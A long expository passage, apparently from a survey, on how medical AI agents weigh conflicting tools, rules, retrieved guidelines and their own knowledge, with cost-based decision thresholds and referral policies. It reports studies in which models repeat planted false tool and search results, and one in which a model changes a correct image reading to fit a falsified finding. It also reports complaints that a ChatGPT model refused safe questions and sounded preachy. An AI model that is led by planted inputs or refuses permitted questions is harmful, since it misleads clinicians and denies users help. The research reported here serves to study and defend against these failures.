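Suppose two attempts follow MedGemma, answer correctly and score 1.2 each, while two follow Lingshu, answer wrongly and score 0.2 each. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct attempt and −1 for each wrong one. The agent becomes more likely to follow MedGemma on similar questions.

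TEA-CXA answered 73.8% of 618 questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu, the better tool, and 69.3% for the same agent without this training. When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, the agent chose the right one 63.8% of the time. The published percentages imply that it did so in 111 of 174 such conflicts, while always following Lingshu would have been right in 98. An oracle that always chose the right tool would have answered about 82.5% of the questions correctly, so TEA-CXA's gain over Lingshu was a little under a third of the largest gain possible from choosing between the tools. On OpenI, the subset with most of the conflicts, the agent chose the right tool only 56.3% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

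Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, use the same kind of training to close this gap. Their system, CSRL, has six tools that estimate whether a chest X-ray shows a given disease. The language model calls the tools and gives its own probability $\hat p$ of the disease. Most of its reward is the Brier reward, where $y$ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not:

$$R_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - (\hat p - y)^2$$

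If the model gives a 0.8 probability that the patient has the disease, its reward is 0.96 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not. The reward is highest on average when the model gives the true probability, so this scoring discourages false certainty.

A smaller *override reward* compares the model with the majority of the tools it called. The model gains 0.1 if it is right and the majority is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong and the majority is right. It therefore gains on average from overruling the majority only when the majority is more likely to be wrong than right. Gan and colleagues also train more often on cases where about half the tools are right, since the model can't learn which tool to follow when all of them agree.

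They tested CSRL on six collections of chest X-rays, four of which came from sources outside the training data.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tool | 0.747 | 0.510 |
| Best tool for each disease | 0.734 | 0.518 |
| Logistic regression on the tools' outputs | 0.716 | 0.506 |
| Majority vote, with ties counted as "no disease" | 0.776 | 0.528 |
| CSRL | 0.822 | 0.578 |

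CSRL was 7.5 points more accurate than the best single tool, though a simple majority vote achieved 2.9 points of that gain. In tests on three of the collections, removing the override reward lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the extra training on disagreements lowered it by 2.2. Using three tools scored 0.776, almost the same as the 0.778 with six.

The gap to an oracle overstates what any training could achieve, because an oracle knows the right answer. If six tools guessed at random on yes-or-no questions, at least one would almost always be right, so an oracle choosing among them would be 98% accurate. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), a small agent classified research papers using a tool that predicts a paper's subject from its citations. The agent copied the tool's answer at least 97.6% of the time and was 48.1% accurate, against 65.6% for an oracle. Wang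 and Vemuri's best routers, which used four standard signals such as the tool's confidence, recovered only a sixth to a third of that gap.

### Tools, types of question and single outputs

A system can base its trust on a tool's overall record, its record on a type of question, or an inspection of the particular output. The Dresden image model, for example, raised a false alarm over a chest drain. Its overall record and its record on scans for a suspected clot were both good, so both would support the alarm, but a checker that looked at the marked spot could see that it was a drain.

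An overall record is the easiest to measure, but it resolves every conflict the same way. A record by type of question is more precise, and TEA-CXA learns something close to it, but it may not carry over to new patients. In the tests of CSRL, choosing the best tool for each disease was less accurate than using one good tool throughout. The choices seem to have favoured CheXagent, which was the most accurate tool on the two training collections but the least accurate on a set of pneumonia images from elsewhere.

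Inspecting single outputs needs no training or past results, but it only works if the output shows its basis, such as an outline that a checker can compare with the scan. A bare "clot, 0.90" can't be checked this way. CSRL learns from past cases but can also use the image and all the tools' outputs for the current patient.

### Do leading models do better?

The answering models in the hijacking study, TEA-CXA and CSRL have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, but larger models tested in 2026 made similar mistakes. Yang, Song and colleagues tested four leading models on 90 questions in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). They put plausible false answers into web search results, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one.

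| Model | False answers it repeated | Right answers it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The last column covers questions that the model had answered correctly without searching. Some of these answers change over time, so following a recent search result is often reasonable. But in the main test of 14 mostly smaller models, the same problem appeared in arithmetic, where the models could check the result themselves. When two Qwen reasoning models gave a calculation tool's wrong number as their answer, they had already written down the correct value in 64% and 73% of those runs. Across all 14 models, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false result.

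A language model's response to a finding can depend more on how the finding arrives than on its content. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

| Model | False finding from a tool | Same finding, attributed to a radiologist |
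|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so it seems to have resisted the tool by ignoring it. In one case, it first described a normal, domed diaphragm, but after reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it said the diaphragm had lost its dome. The pilot had only 20 questions, and the tool's and radiologist's findings differed in format as well as source. The radiologist's finding also appeared in the prompt, while the models had to request the tool's, which Sonnet 5 often didn't do.

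Ignoring a correct tool is also an error. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) counts it separately in 1,000 tasks from medicine, finance, law and other fields. The best of 19 models used its tools properly in 86% of cases. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that in mathematics, models followed their own reasoning more than half the time when it conflicted with a tool. Training or instructions that simply make a model more sceptical of tools could therefore make this error more common.

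The newest models have had less testing of this kind. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) describes two attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 to interpret sets of knee scans with the help of additional AI readers. In one, it reconciled the readers' disagreements and got all six answers right. In the other, it rechecked the disputed findings but still failed.

Labels and warnings have helped little. In a test by Yang and colleagues on six models, labelling search results as low-reliability reduced the share of false answers the models repeated only from 75% to 70%. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gave Claude Opus 5 false codes for made-up items. The model repeated 14 of 24 codes from plain tool results and 15 of 24 from results labelled as unchecked. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool every time and repeated none of 96 false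 codes.

Withholding a suspect result from the model works better than warning the model about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on data services that returned plausible but wrong numbers. The agents gave wrong answers in 74% of cases without protection, about 70% with a warning, and 1.7% when a program withheld the suspect value. However, the program did not recover the right value and only made the agents decline to answer. Letting the agents answer "cannot be determined" after a warning reduced wrong answers to 18%, with a range of 0% to 59% across models.

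If a hospital can check only some of its AI modules' findings, it may do best to check the reassuring ones. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models notes from an analysis program and had them look for security flaws in software. Notes that wrongly reported a safety check as present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. Notes that wrongly reported a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. Verifying each note in a separate call recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but for another the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. If medical agents behave the same way, they are more likely to accept an image model's false "no clot" than its false "clot".

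## How do the stakes of a case change the choice?

Whether to treat the breathless patient depends on how likely a clot is and how much harm each possible error would do. Designers often merge these two quantities. Depending on the harms, treatment can be right even when a clot is unlikely, or wrong even when one is probable.

### The decision threshold

Let $p$ be the probability of a clot. Treating a patient who has no clot costs $C_N$ (needless action), leaving a clot untreated costs $C_M$ (missed action), and a correct decision costs nothing. Treating then has an expected loss of $(1-p)\,C_N$, and not treating has an expected loss of $p\,C_M$. Treating is better when

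$$(1-p)\,C_N < p\,C_M, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_N}{C_N + C_M}$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If a missed clot costs 20 and needless treatment costs 5, the threshold is 5/25 = 0.20. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the doctors don't have to put a number on either harm. They only have to agree that one missed clot is as bad as four needless treatments. (Chow's rule, with its single cost of error, can't express this.)

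The plain average of the three modules' probabilities of a clot is 0.60, well above the treatment threshold of 0.20. The knowledge graph's probability of 0.30 is also above the threshold, although its answer is "no clot" with confidence 0.70. A module should therefore pass on its probability as well as its answer, because "no clot" alone would hide a risk high enough to justify treatment.

Now suppose the patient had an operation last week, and the predicted risk of a serious bleed raises the harm of needless treatment to 60. The threshold becomes 60/80 = 0.75. The probability of a clot has not changed, but the treatment now depends on the formula used to combine the modules. The plain average (0.60) and the logarithmic pool (0.64) are below the threshold, while the multiplied odds (0.85) and the image model alone (0.90) are above it.

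Even a threshold of 0.75 is probably too low. Blood thinners can also cause bleeding in a patient who does have a clot, so a high bleeding risk reduces the benefit of treating it. If that halves the net harm of a missed clot to 10, the threshold rises to 60/70 = 0.86, and the probability from multiplying the odds is also below it.

### When the predicted harm is wrong

A model also estimates the bleeding risk, and that estimate can be as badly calibrated as any confidence score. Suppose the loss from needless treatment is proportional to the predicted risk, and the model overstates this patient's risk threefold. The true loss is then 20 instead of 60, and the true threshold for treatment is 0.50. At a clot probability of 0.60, the system withholds the drug, with an expected loss of 0.6 × 20 = 12, when treating would have had an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. Checking the clot modules would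 not reveal this mistake, because their probability was correct.

Raising the penalty from 5 to 60 implies that this patient's bleeding risk is twelve times the usual risk. The established bleeding scores rank patients too poorly to support that. A calibrated model that ranked patients this poorly would seldom predict a risk far from the average. A designer could limit how far such a model can move the threshold, and use fixed rules for extreme dangers such as active bleeding.

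### Why a veto belongs outside the weighting

As the consequences of needless action get worse, the decision threshold approaches 1. A veto in effect sets it at 1 and doesn't require a prediction of harm.

The rule loses this force if the designer averages the rules engine's output with those of the other modules. If the engine returns 0 during active bleeding, the plain average of the four outputs is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0)/4 = 0.45. This is still above 0.20, so a bleeding patient gets a blood thinner. In a logarithmic pool, that zero makes the combined probability zero, so the system withholds the drug but also reports that there is no clot. The patient may well have one and need another treatment, such as a filter in the large vein leading to the heart. The rule is only about the drug, so the system should apply it after combining the other modules' probabilities.

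*CLIN-LLM* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks one of 24 diseases from a description of symptoms, then uses a language model to write a treatment plan. A separate program checks the finished plan against a database of drug interactions and against antibiotic rules, for example that a probable viral infection doesn't call for antibiotics. It corrects any violation or sends the plan to a pharmacist. The paper reports 67% fewer unsafe antibiotic suggestions than from GPT-5, which had no such filter. The two systems also differ in their language models and source material, so the rules may account for only part of the difference.

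### What rules cannot do

A veto has no effect in a case that nobody foresaw. Designers can reduce this risk with a cautious default. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that two hospitals used to monitor COVID-19 patients. Every patient starts at amber, and rules can move the patient to red (high risk), green (low risk) or "uncertain" if data are missing. If no rule covers a combination of symptoms, the patient stays at amber instead of being rated low risk.

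Sivasothy and colleagues note that guidelines go out of date and differ between medical organisations, and that clinicians and developers need several rounds of work to write a rule set. They tested whether eight language models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, could speed this up by writing the COVID-19 rules. On 3,277 assessments of 109 patients, the models' rules assigned the same level as the clinicians' rules 32% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. The models' rules may be good enough for a first draft, but a doctor would have to correct them before use.

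Finally, two rules can apply to the same patient and give different answers. *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis* (Tachmazidis, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a system for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults. One rule answers "yes" when a patient scores high in a diagnostic interview. Another refers the patient to an expert when several signs suggest other problems, such as anxiety or drug use, that can look like ADHD. The system refers a patient who meets both conditions, because the specialist who supplied the rules ranked referral above "yes". That ranking was the specialist's judgement and can't be derived from the rules.

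Adding more rules also has a drawback. Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026) write in *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* that rule-based prescribing systems often produce so many alerts that clinicians tire of them. Their proposed design, which is still only a concept, keeps fixed checks on doses and drug interactions but ranks the warnings by how serious the harm would be.

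### Turning guidelines into decision graphs

Much of the labour lies in translating a guideline into rules that a program can run. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Radiology Guideline-Derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, automated this in three steps:

1. A language model splits the guideline into sections and collects the definitions of its terms.
2. It turns each section into conditions, such as "diameter below 10 cm", and rules that combine them with "and", "or" and "not". It then merges the sections into one graph, including exceptions that appear elsewhere in the document.
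3. For each patient, a fast model called Jev answers only the small questions, such as whether a cyst has a certain feature. An ordinary program applies the logic and records the path to the recommendation.

The method raised Jev's accuracy from 57.3% to 90.8% on 347 written cases. The table gives the accuracy for each guideline in per cent.

| Method | Kidney cysts | Masses near the ovaries | Thyroid nodules |
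|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 61.4 | 72.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved guideline passages | 86.6 | 84.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o with the graph | 89.0 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Jev with the graph | 93.7 | 92.3 | 85.4 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might need the graph less. Zhou and Chen also produced some of the reference answers by applying the guideline themselves, so the test partly measures how closely the system follows the guideline and not whether patients would fare better.

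The remaining errors came largely from misread wording. In 11 of the 15 thyroid cases that Jev got wrong with the graph, it took "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" to mean "irregular margins". The program then applied the logic correctly to this false finding and sent the patient down a higher-risk branch.

Zhou and Chen compared the graph's 276 rules with the guidelines and found that 10 had no support. This check can't detect guideline rules missing from the graph. An unsupported rule does the most damage as a veto, because no other module can outvote it. A doctor should therefore check at least every rule that forbids an action. Compiling a new edition of a guideline would be quick, but somebody has to notice that it has been published.

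### Which cases deserve a doctor's time?

When a system refers a case, it avoids the loss that it would risk by acting alone. If the reviewing doctor were always right, a review would save the expected loss of the better automatic action:

$$V = \min\bigl\{\,p\,C_M,\ (1-p)\,C_N\,\bigr\}$$

In the table, a missed clot always costs 20. Needless treatment costs 5 at an ordinary bleeding risk and 60 at a high one.

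| Bleeding risk | Probability of a clot | Confidence in the likelier answer | Better automatic action | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.60 | Don't treat | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.80 | Either | 4 |
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.60 | Treat | 2 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.95 | Don't treat | 1 |

A system that referred the least confident cases for review would give the two patients at 0.60 equal priority, although a review is worth six times as much for the one with the high bleeding risk. It would also give the patient at 0.20 too low a priority. Reviews are worth most near the decision threshold, which is often far from 0.5.

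The system should refer a case when $V$ exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs 1, the system refers patients with an ordinary bleeding risk when their probability of a clot is between 0.05 and 0.80. Real doctors make mistakes, which lowers the value of a review and narrows this range.

### Referral with a fixed staff

CLIN-LLM decides which cases to refer based only on uncertainty. It runs its classifier several times, each with a random part of the network switched off, and flags a case if the results vary too much. Hasan and colleagues set the limit for this variation using their 240 validation cases, and the system flagged about 18%. The limit is the same for impetigo, a skin infection, as for pneumonia.

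One of the CLIN-LLM examples resembles the running case. The system diagnosed pneumonia in a patient with trouble breathing and chest pressure, and recommended antibiotics, an oxygen check and possibly an X-ray. Under its published procedure, it writes treatment plans only for cases it has not flagged, so its uncertainty must have been below the limit. The reviewing clinicians approved the plan. But a lung clot or a heart attack can cause the same symptoms, so a system that took the stakes into account would have had good reason to refer this patient.

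At the reported 98% accuracy and 18% referral rate, the classifier made about 5 errors in 240 cases, and about 43 cases went to review. Even if the flags caught every error, about 38 of those reviews would only confirm a correct diagnosis.

At this rate, a hospital with 1,000 cases a day would have 180 reviews a day, which would take 30 hours of doctors' time at ten minutes each. The daily number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12, so a staff that could handle exactly 180 would fall behind on nearly half of days.

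If the staff can review only 100 cases a day, the referral rate can't exceed 10% for long, wherever the designer sets the limit on doubt. The hospital then has to choose the 100 cases in which a review is worth most, which it can do by raising the assumed cost of a review until the queue is short enough. Raising the cost from 1 to 3 shrinks the referral range for patients with an ordinary bleeding risk from 0.05–0.80 to 0.15–0.40, while the high-risk patient at 0.60 stays in the queue.

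### Answering only when two models agree

The ADHD system uses agreement between two models, instead of a confidence score, to decide which patients to refer. One model is a decision tree fitted to past patients, which outputs "yes" or "no". The other is a knowledge model built from the specialist's rules, which outputs "yes", "no" or "expert". The system gives an answer only if the two outputs match, and otherwise refers the patient to a senior specialist. In the first test, on 69 patients, it referred 34 and got 3 of the other 35 wrong.

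In *Diagnosing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using artificial intelligence* (2023), Chen, Tachmazidis and colleagues refitted the decision tree and evaluated the system on 501 patients of the British health service that uses it.

| Result | Patients | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 78 | 26 |
| "No" | 115 | 6 |
| Referred | 308 (61.5%) | – |

The published accuracy of 93.6% counts all 308 referrals as correct. By that measure, a system that referred everyone would be 100% accurate. The system gave 193 patients an answer and was correct for 161 of them, or 83.4%.

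Requiring both models to agree made very little difference. The knowledge model alone referred 297 patients, and disagreement with the decision tree added only 11. In those 11 cases, the knowledge model's answer was wrong 6 times and right 5 times. The requirement probably made little difference because the tree uses just two scores, both from the diagnostic interview that the knowledge model also relies on, so the models tend to make the same mistakes.

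The system also treats the two kinds of error alike, although a wrong "yes" may lead to needless stimulants and a wrong "no" may leave a patient without help. A third of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 5% of its "no" answers. If the clinic accepted only the "no" answers, 95% of them would be right, but the referral rate would rise to 77%. That is a serious drawback, because Chen and colleagues report waits of up to three years for an assessment. Previously every patient needed a senior specialist, so even a referral rate of 61.5% frees more than a third of those appointments, provided that less senior staff can catch the errors in the cases not referred.

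### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is an example of routing by predicted harm on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that the service would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before answering, and OpenAI's reason for using them was that they followed safety guidelines more consistently. The switch depended on the danger to the user, not on the first model's confidence in its own reply.

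Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router worked message by message and covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* described a user's tests in which harmless emotional messages also triggered the switch.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and says that useful detection requires tolerating some false positives. A detector that caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would, in a million messages, flag 450 of the 500 that contain such signs and about 10,000 that do not. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

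Routing a message can still be sensible when the chance of a crisis is only 4%. If missing a crisis is 100 times as bad as switching needlessly, which makes the reply slower or stiffer, the decision threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Sending the same 10,450 messages to human reviewers would cost far more per message, so it would need a much higher threshold.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did, and began routing these conversations to it instead. Because the faster model was now better trained, switching to the slower one no longer helped. OpenAI retired both models from ChatGPT in February 2026.

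ChatGPT also cut back on routing by difficulty. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025, ChatGPT stopped switching users on the free and low-priced Go plans to a reasoning model for harder questions.

Too much caution can also make a system less useful. In *GPT-5.3 Instant* (March 2026), OpenAI acknowledged complaints that the previous version refused questions it could have answered safely and sounded preachy on sensitive topics. Risk predictions can also miss people who need protection. According to The Insider's *WSJ*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's age-prediction system at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the 100 million users under 18 each week would go without the protections meant for them.

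Recent tests differ on how well ChatGPT handles distress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The same month, Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reported on tests of teenagers' accounts by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media. ChatGPT failed to recommend a hotline or professional help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should. The tests used different standards, since OpenAI measured compliance with its own policy and the institute decided for itself when a referral was necessary. The institute's testers also talked about suicide and self-harm on new accounts for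 up to an hour without triggering an alert to parents, while much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did trigger alerts.

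## When should outside knowledge overrule the language model?

Suppose the scan confirms the breathless patient's clot, and the doctor asks which of two blood thinners to use. The language model answers drug A from its training, but a search of the hospital's guidelines finds a passage that favours drug B. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from conflicts between two retrieved texts or between a model's own answers to differently worded questions.

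### Repaired and spoiled answers

Language models need correcting because medicine changes after their training. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed between two editions of a guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1% of the time. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a European urology guideline that recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2024. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that use.

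But outside text can also spoil a right answer. In *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 77.5% of yes-or-no health questions correctly on its own, 97.5% with a correct document and 64.5% with an incorrect one. Given both documents, it scored 94.5% if the correct one came first and 81.1% if it came second. (The prompts told the model to answer from the documents, so part of the loss is obedience.)

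Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model gets right alone, $r$ the share of its wrong answers that outside knowledge repairs, and $s$ the share of its right answers that outside knowledge spoils. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

With $r = 0.40$ and $s = 0.10$, a model that is right 60% of the time gains 10 points, but one that is right 90% of the time loses 5, because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports a net loss of 3.0 points even for a weak model that knew only 18.5% of the answers. Retrieval raised accuracy by 8.0 points on the questions the model didn't know but lowered it by 51.2 points on those it did.

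The two rates also depend on the model. *M4-RAG* (2025) found that larger models kept more of their right answers when retrieval was poor, but accepted fewer corrections when it was good. Evidence is mixed on whether models that know the answer are less likely to be misled. *IRB* (2026) reports that such models tended to keep their answer when the retrieved text was wrong. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied text at least 94% of the time, no matter how certain they were of their own answer.

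On medical questions, retrieval often corrects about as many answers as it spoils. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of questions and found that retrieval usually changed the results by only 1 or 2 points. Poor searches may be one reason. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts judged only 22% of the retrieved passages relevant.

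A language model's training already covers much of what a public source contains. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave four OpenAI models access to a public medical knowledge graph, which changed their exam accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction. When the graph instead held invented facts, which the models could not have learned in training, the same method raised accuracy from roughly chance (about 22%) to nearly 100%. Outside knowledge should therefore help most with recent changes and a hospital's own records.

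A language model given a correct update may still not fully replace the old advice. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models an old recommendation together with the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in 77.9%.

### Med-TrustRouter step by step

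Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, built a router for these conflicts, called Med-TrustRouter. Its default is the language model's direct answer, which it replaces only if another candidate looks better. It works in five steps:

1. The system produces five candidate answers. The *direct* answer uses the question alone. *Retrieval* uses a retrieved passage, and *reflection* reviews a supplied chain of reasoning. For *verification*, a second model from another family checks the direct answer without seeing the passage. For *reconciliation*, the first model writes down what it knows and compares that with the passage.
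2. The system computes 53 signals. The second model judges whether the passage is trustworthy, relevant and sufficient. Other signals record which candidates agree and how confident the direct answer is.
3. For each candidate $a$, 30 logistic regressions turn the signals into estimates of its chance of being right. Each regression comes from a different random resample of past questions. Their average is $\mu_a$, and their standard deviation $\sigma_a$ serves as the uncertainty.
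4. Each candidate gets a score, which is its gain over the direct answer minus a penalty for uncertainty:

$$s_a = (\mu_a - \mu_{\text{direct}}) - 0.25\,\sigma_a$$

5. The top-scoring candidate replaces the direct answer only if it passes three tests. Its score must be at least 0.02 above the direct answer's score, its uncertainty must be at most 0.30, and its score must be at least −0.05. Otherwise the direct answer stands.

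The system skips the safety tests only if the second model marks the passage as trustworthy. It then takes whichever of retrieval and reflection scores higher. Zhang, Zeng and Xin added this exception because the direct answer often lacks the necessary knowledge in such cases, and a cautious default would leave it uncorrected.

For the choice of blood thinner, suppose the second model is uncertain about the passage, so the exception doesn't apply. The estimates are invented.

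| Candidate | Answer | Chance of being right | Uncertainty | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Drug A | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Retrieval | Drug B | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Reflection | Drug B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Verification | Drug A | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Reconciliation | Drug B | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Reconciliation scores highest because its estimate is less uncertain than retrieval's. It leads the direct answer by 0.14 and passes all three tests, so the system answers drug B.

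The table also shows three candidates that give the same answer. They must have the same chance of being right, but the system estimates each one's chance separately and doesn't require the estimates to match. This can change the decision. If retrieval had an estimate of 0.62 and an uncertainty of 0.32, it would have the top score, 0.16, but fail the uncertainty test. Because the system tests only the top candidate, it would then return drug A, even though reconciliation also gives drug B and passes every test.

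The tests are also easy to pass. The direct answer loses points for uncertainty, so a candidate can replace it even if the candidate has a lower estimated chance of being right. For example, a direct answer at 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.20 scores −0.05. A candidate at 0.49 with an uncertainty of 0.04 scores −0.02, which is enough to replace it.

### Results

Three of the evaluation's seven settings were ordinary sets of medical questions. In the other four, the system received false material that a language model had written to support a particular wrong option, either as a retrieved passage or as a chain of reasoning. Zhang, Zeng and Xin used 40% of the questions to fit the router, 20% to set its thresholds and the remaining 2,377 to test it. They withheld any signal that would reveal which set a question came from. The main language model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

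The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the average weights all seven settings equally. InstructRAG, the competing method with the best average, has the model explain how the retrieved text relates to the answer.

| Method | Average | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.0 | 48.1 |
| Always using retrieval | 56.4 | 21.7 |
| Most common answer among the five candidates | 75.8 | 59.8 |
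| Vote weighted by fixed trust scores | 77.2 | 51.9 |
| InstructRAG | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| Med-TrustRouter | 78.9 | 69.2 |
| Oracle choosing among the five candidates | 90.9 | 81.3 |

Voting did worse than the router because the false material misleads several candidates at once. Fixed thresholds also transferred badly. When Zhang, Zeng and Xin replaced the main model with the much smaller qwen3-8b, a hand-written router using the same signals fell to 35.1% in its worst setting. The learned router, refitted to the small model's results, reached 52.9%.

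### Where the gain comes from

In the run with published results for each setting, 84% of the router's average gain over the direct answer comes from PubMedQA, whose questions ask what a medical study found. The router answers 70.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 48.1% for the direct answer. The exception for trustworthy evidence applied to 99.2% of the PubMedQA questions, so the safety tests contributed almost nothing to this gain.

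A much simpler rule could therefore do nearly as well. Using retrieval on PubMedQA and the direct answer everywhere else would score 78.1% on average and 68.0% in the worst setting. A real system wouldn't know which dataset a question came from, but the second model's judgement of the passage is a good substitute. On the questions used for fitting and tuning, that judgement was about 93% to 94% accurate at separating PubMedQA's genuine abstracts from false passages.

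The paper's "do-no-harm" fallback limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. In the four corrupted settings, the router corrected 93 wrong answers but made 75 right ones wrong, a net gain of 18 in 1,665 questions. Depending on the setting, it overturned between 4.0% and 12.9% of the right direct answers. In the smallest setting, with 85 questions, it reduced the right answers from 62 to 58.

Med-TrustRouter's average lead over InstructRAG is about 1 point, which is within the range of chance. InstructRAG was more accurate in five of the seven settings, got more questions right in total (2,020 against 1,995) and needs only one model call. Med-TrustRouter leads on average because the average gives a setting with 97 questions the same weight as one with 927. Its advantage in the worst setting is larger, but depends on those 97 questions, of which Med-TrustRouter got 69 right and InstructRAG 53.

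Zhang, Zeng and Xin acknowledge that the second model might fail to detect a new kind of false material, but they expect the system to fall back towards the direct answer when that happens. It will do so only if the second model is uncertain. If the second model marks a false passage as trustworthy, the exception rules out the direct answer and skips the safety tests. The uncertainty estimate wouldn't help either, because 30 regressions fitted to the same kinds of corruption can all be wrong in the same way.

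The router is also more expensive to run than the direct answer, at an estimated $6.94 per thousand questions compared with $0.87, and it needs about 5.8 model calls per question. A hospital would have to collect questions with known answers to fit the router, and refit it after changing the language model. The tests used text as the outside knowledge, so they don't show how well the router would handle facts from a knowledge graph.

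A system can save computation by consulting outside knowledge only when its draft answer seems to need it. In *When Retrieval Helps* (2026), a mental-health system first writes an answer from the model's own knowledge and keeps it unless a set of scores indicates that retrieval would help. For questions about suicide, abuse or unsafe medication, a fixed rule triggers retrieval regardless of the scores.

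### How often is the outside source right?

About 70% of the questions in the Med-TrustRouter test came with false material. A hospital's guidelines should be right far more often, so the best policy there is different.

A fixed instruction can't adapt to this difference. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested language models with facts from a knowledge graph. Under a strict instruction, F1 was 0.579 with the right facts but 0.005 with facts that belonged to another question. Under an instruction that also allowed the model's own knowledge, F1 was 0.627 with the right facts and 0.231 with the wrong ones.

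Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain why every fixed rule has this problem. Let $f$ be the share of cases in which the outside source gives the right answer. A fixed rule's expected score is then

$$f \times (\text{score when the source is right}) + (1-f) \times (\text{score when it is wrong})$$

This is a straight line in $f$. Always following the source is best when $f$ is near 1, and ignoring it may be best when $f$ is near 0. If $f$ is known, a system can switch between policies and do at least as well as any fixed rule at every value of $f$.

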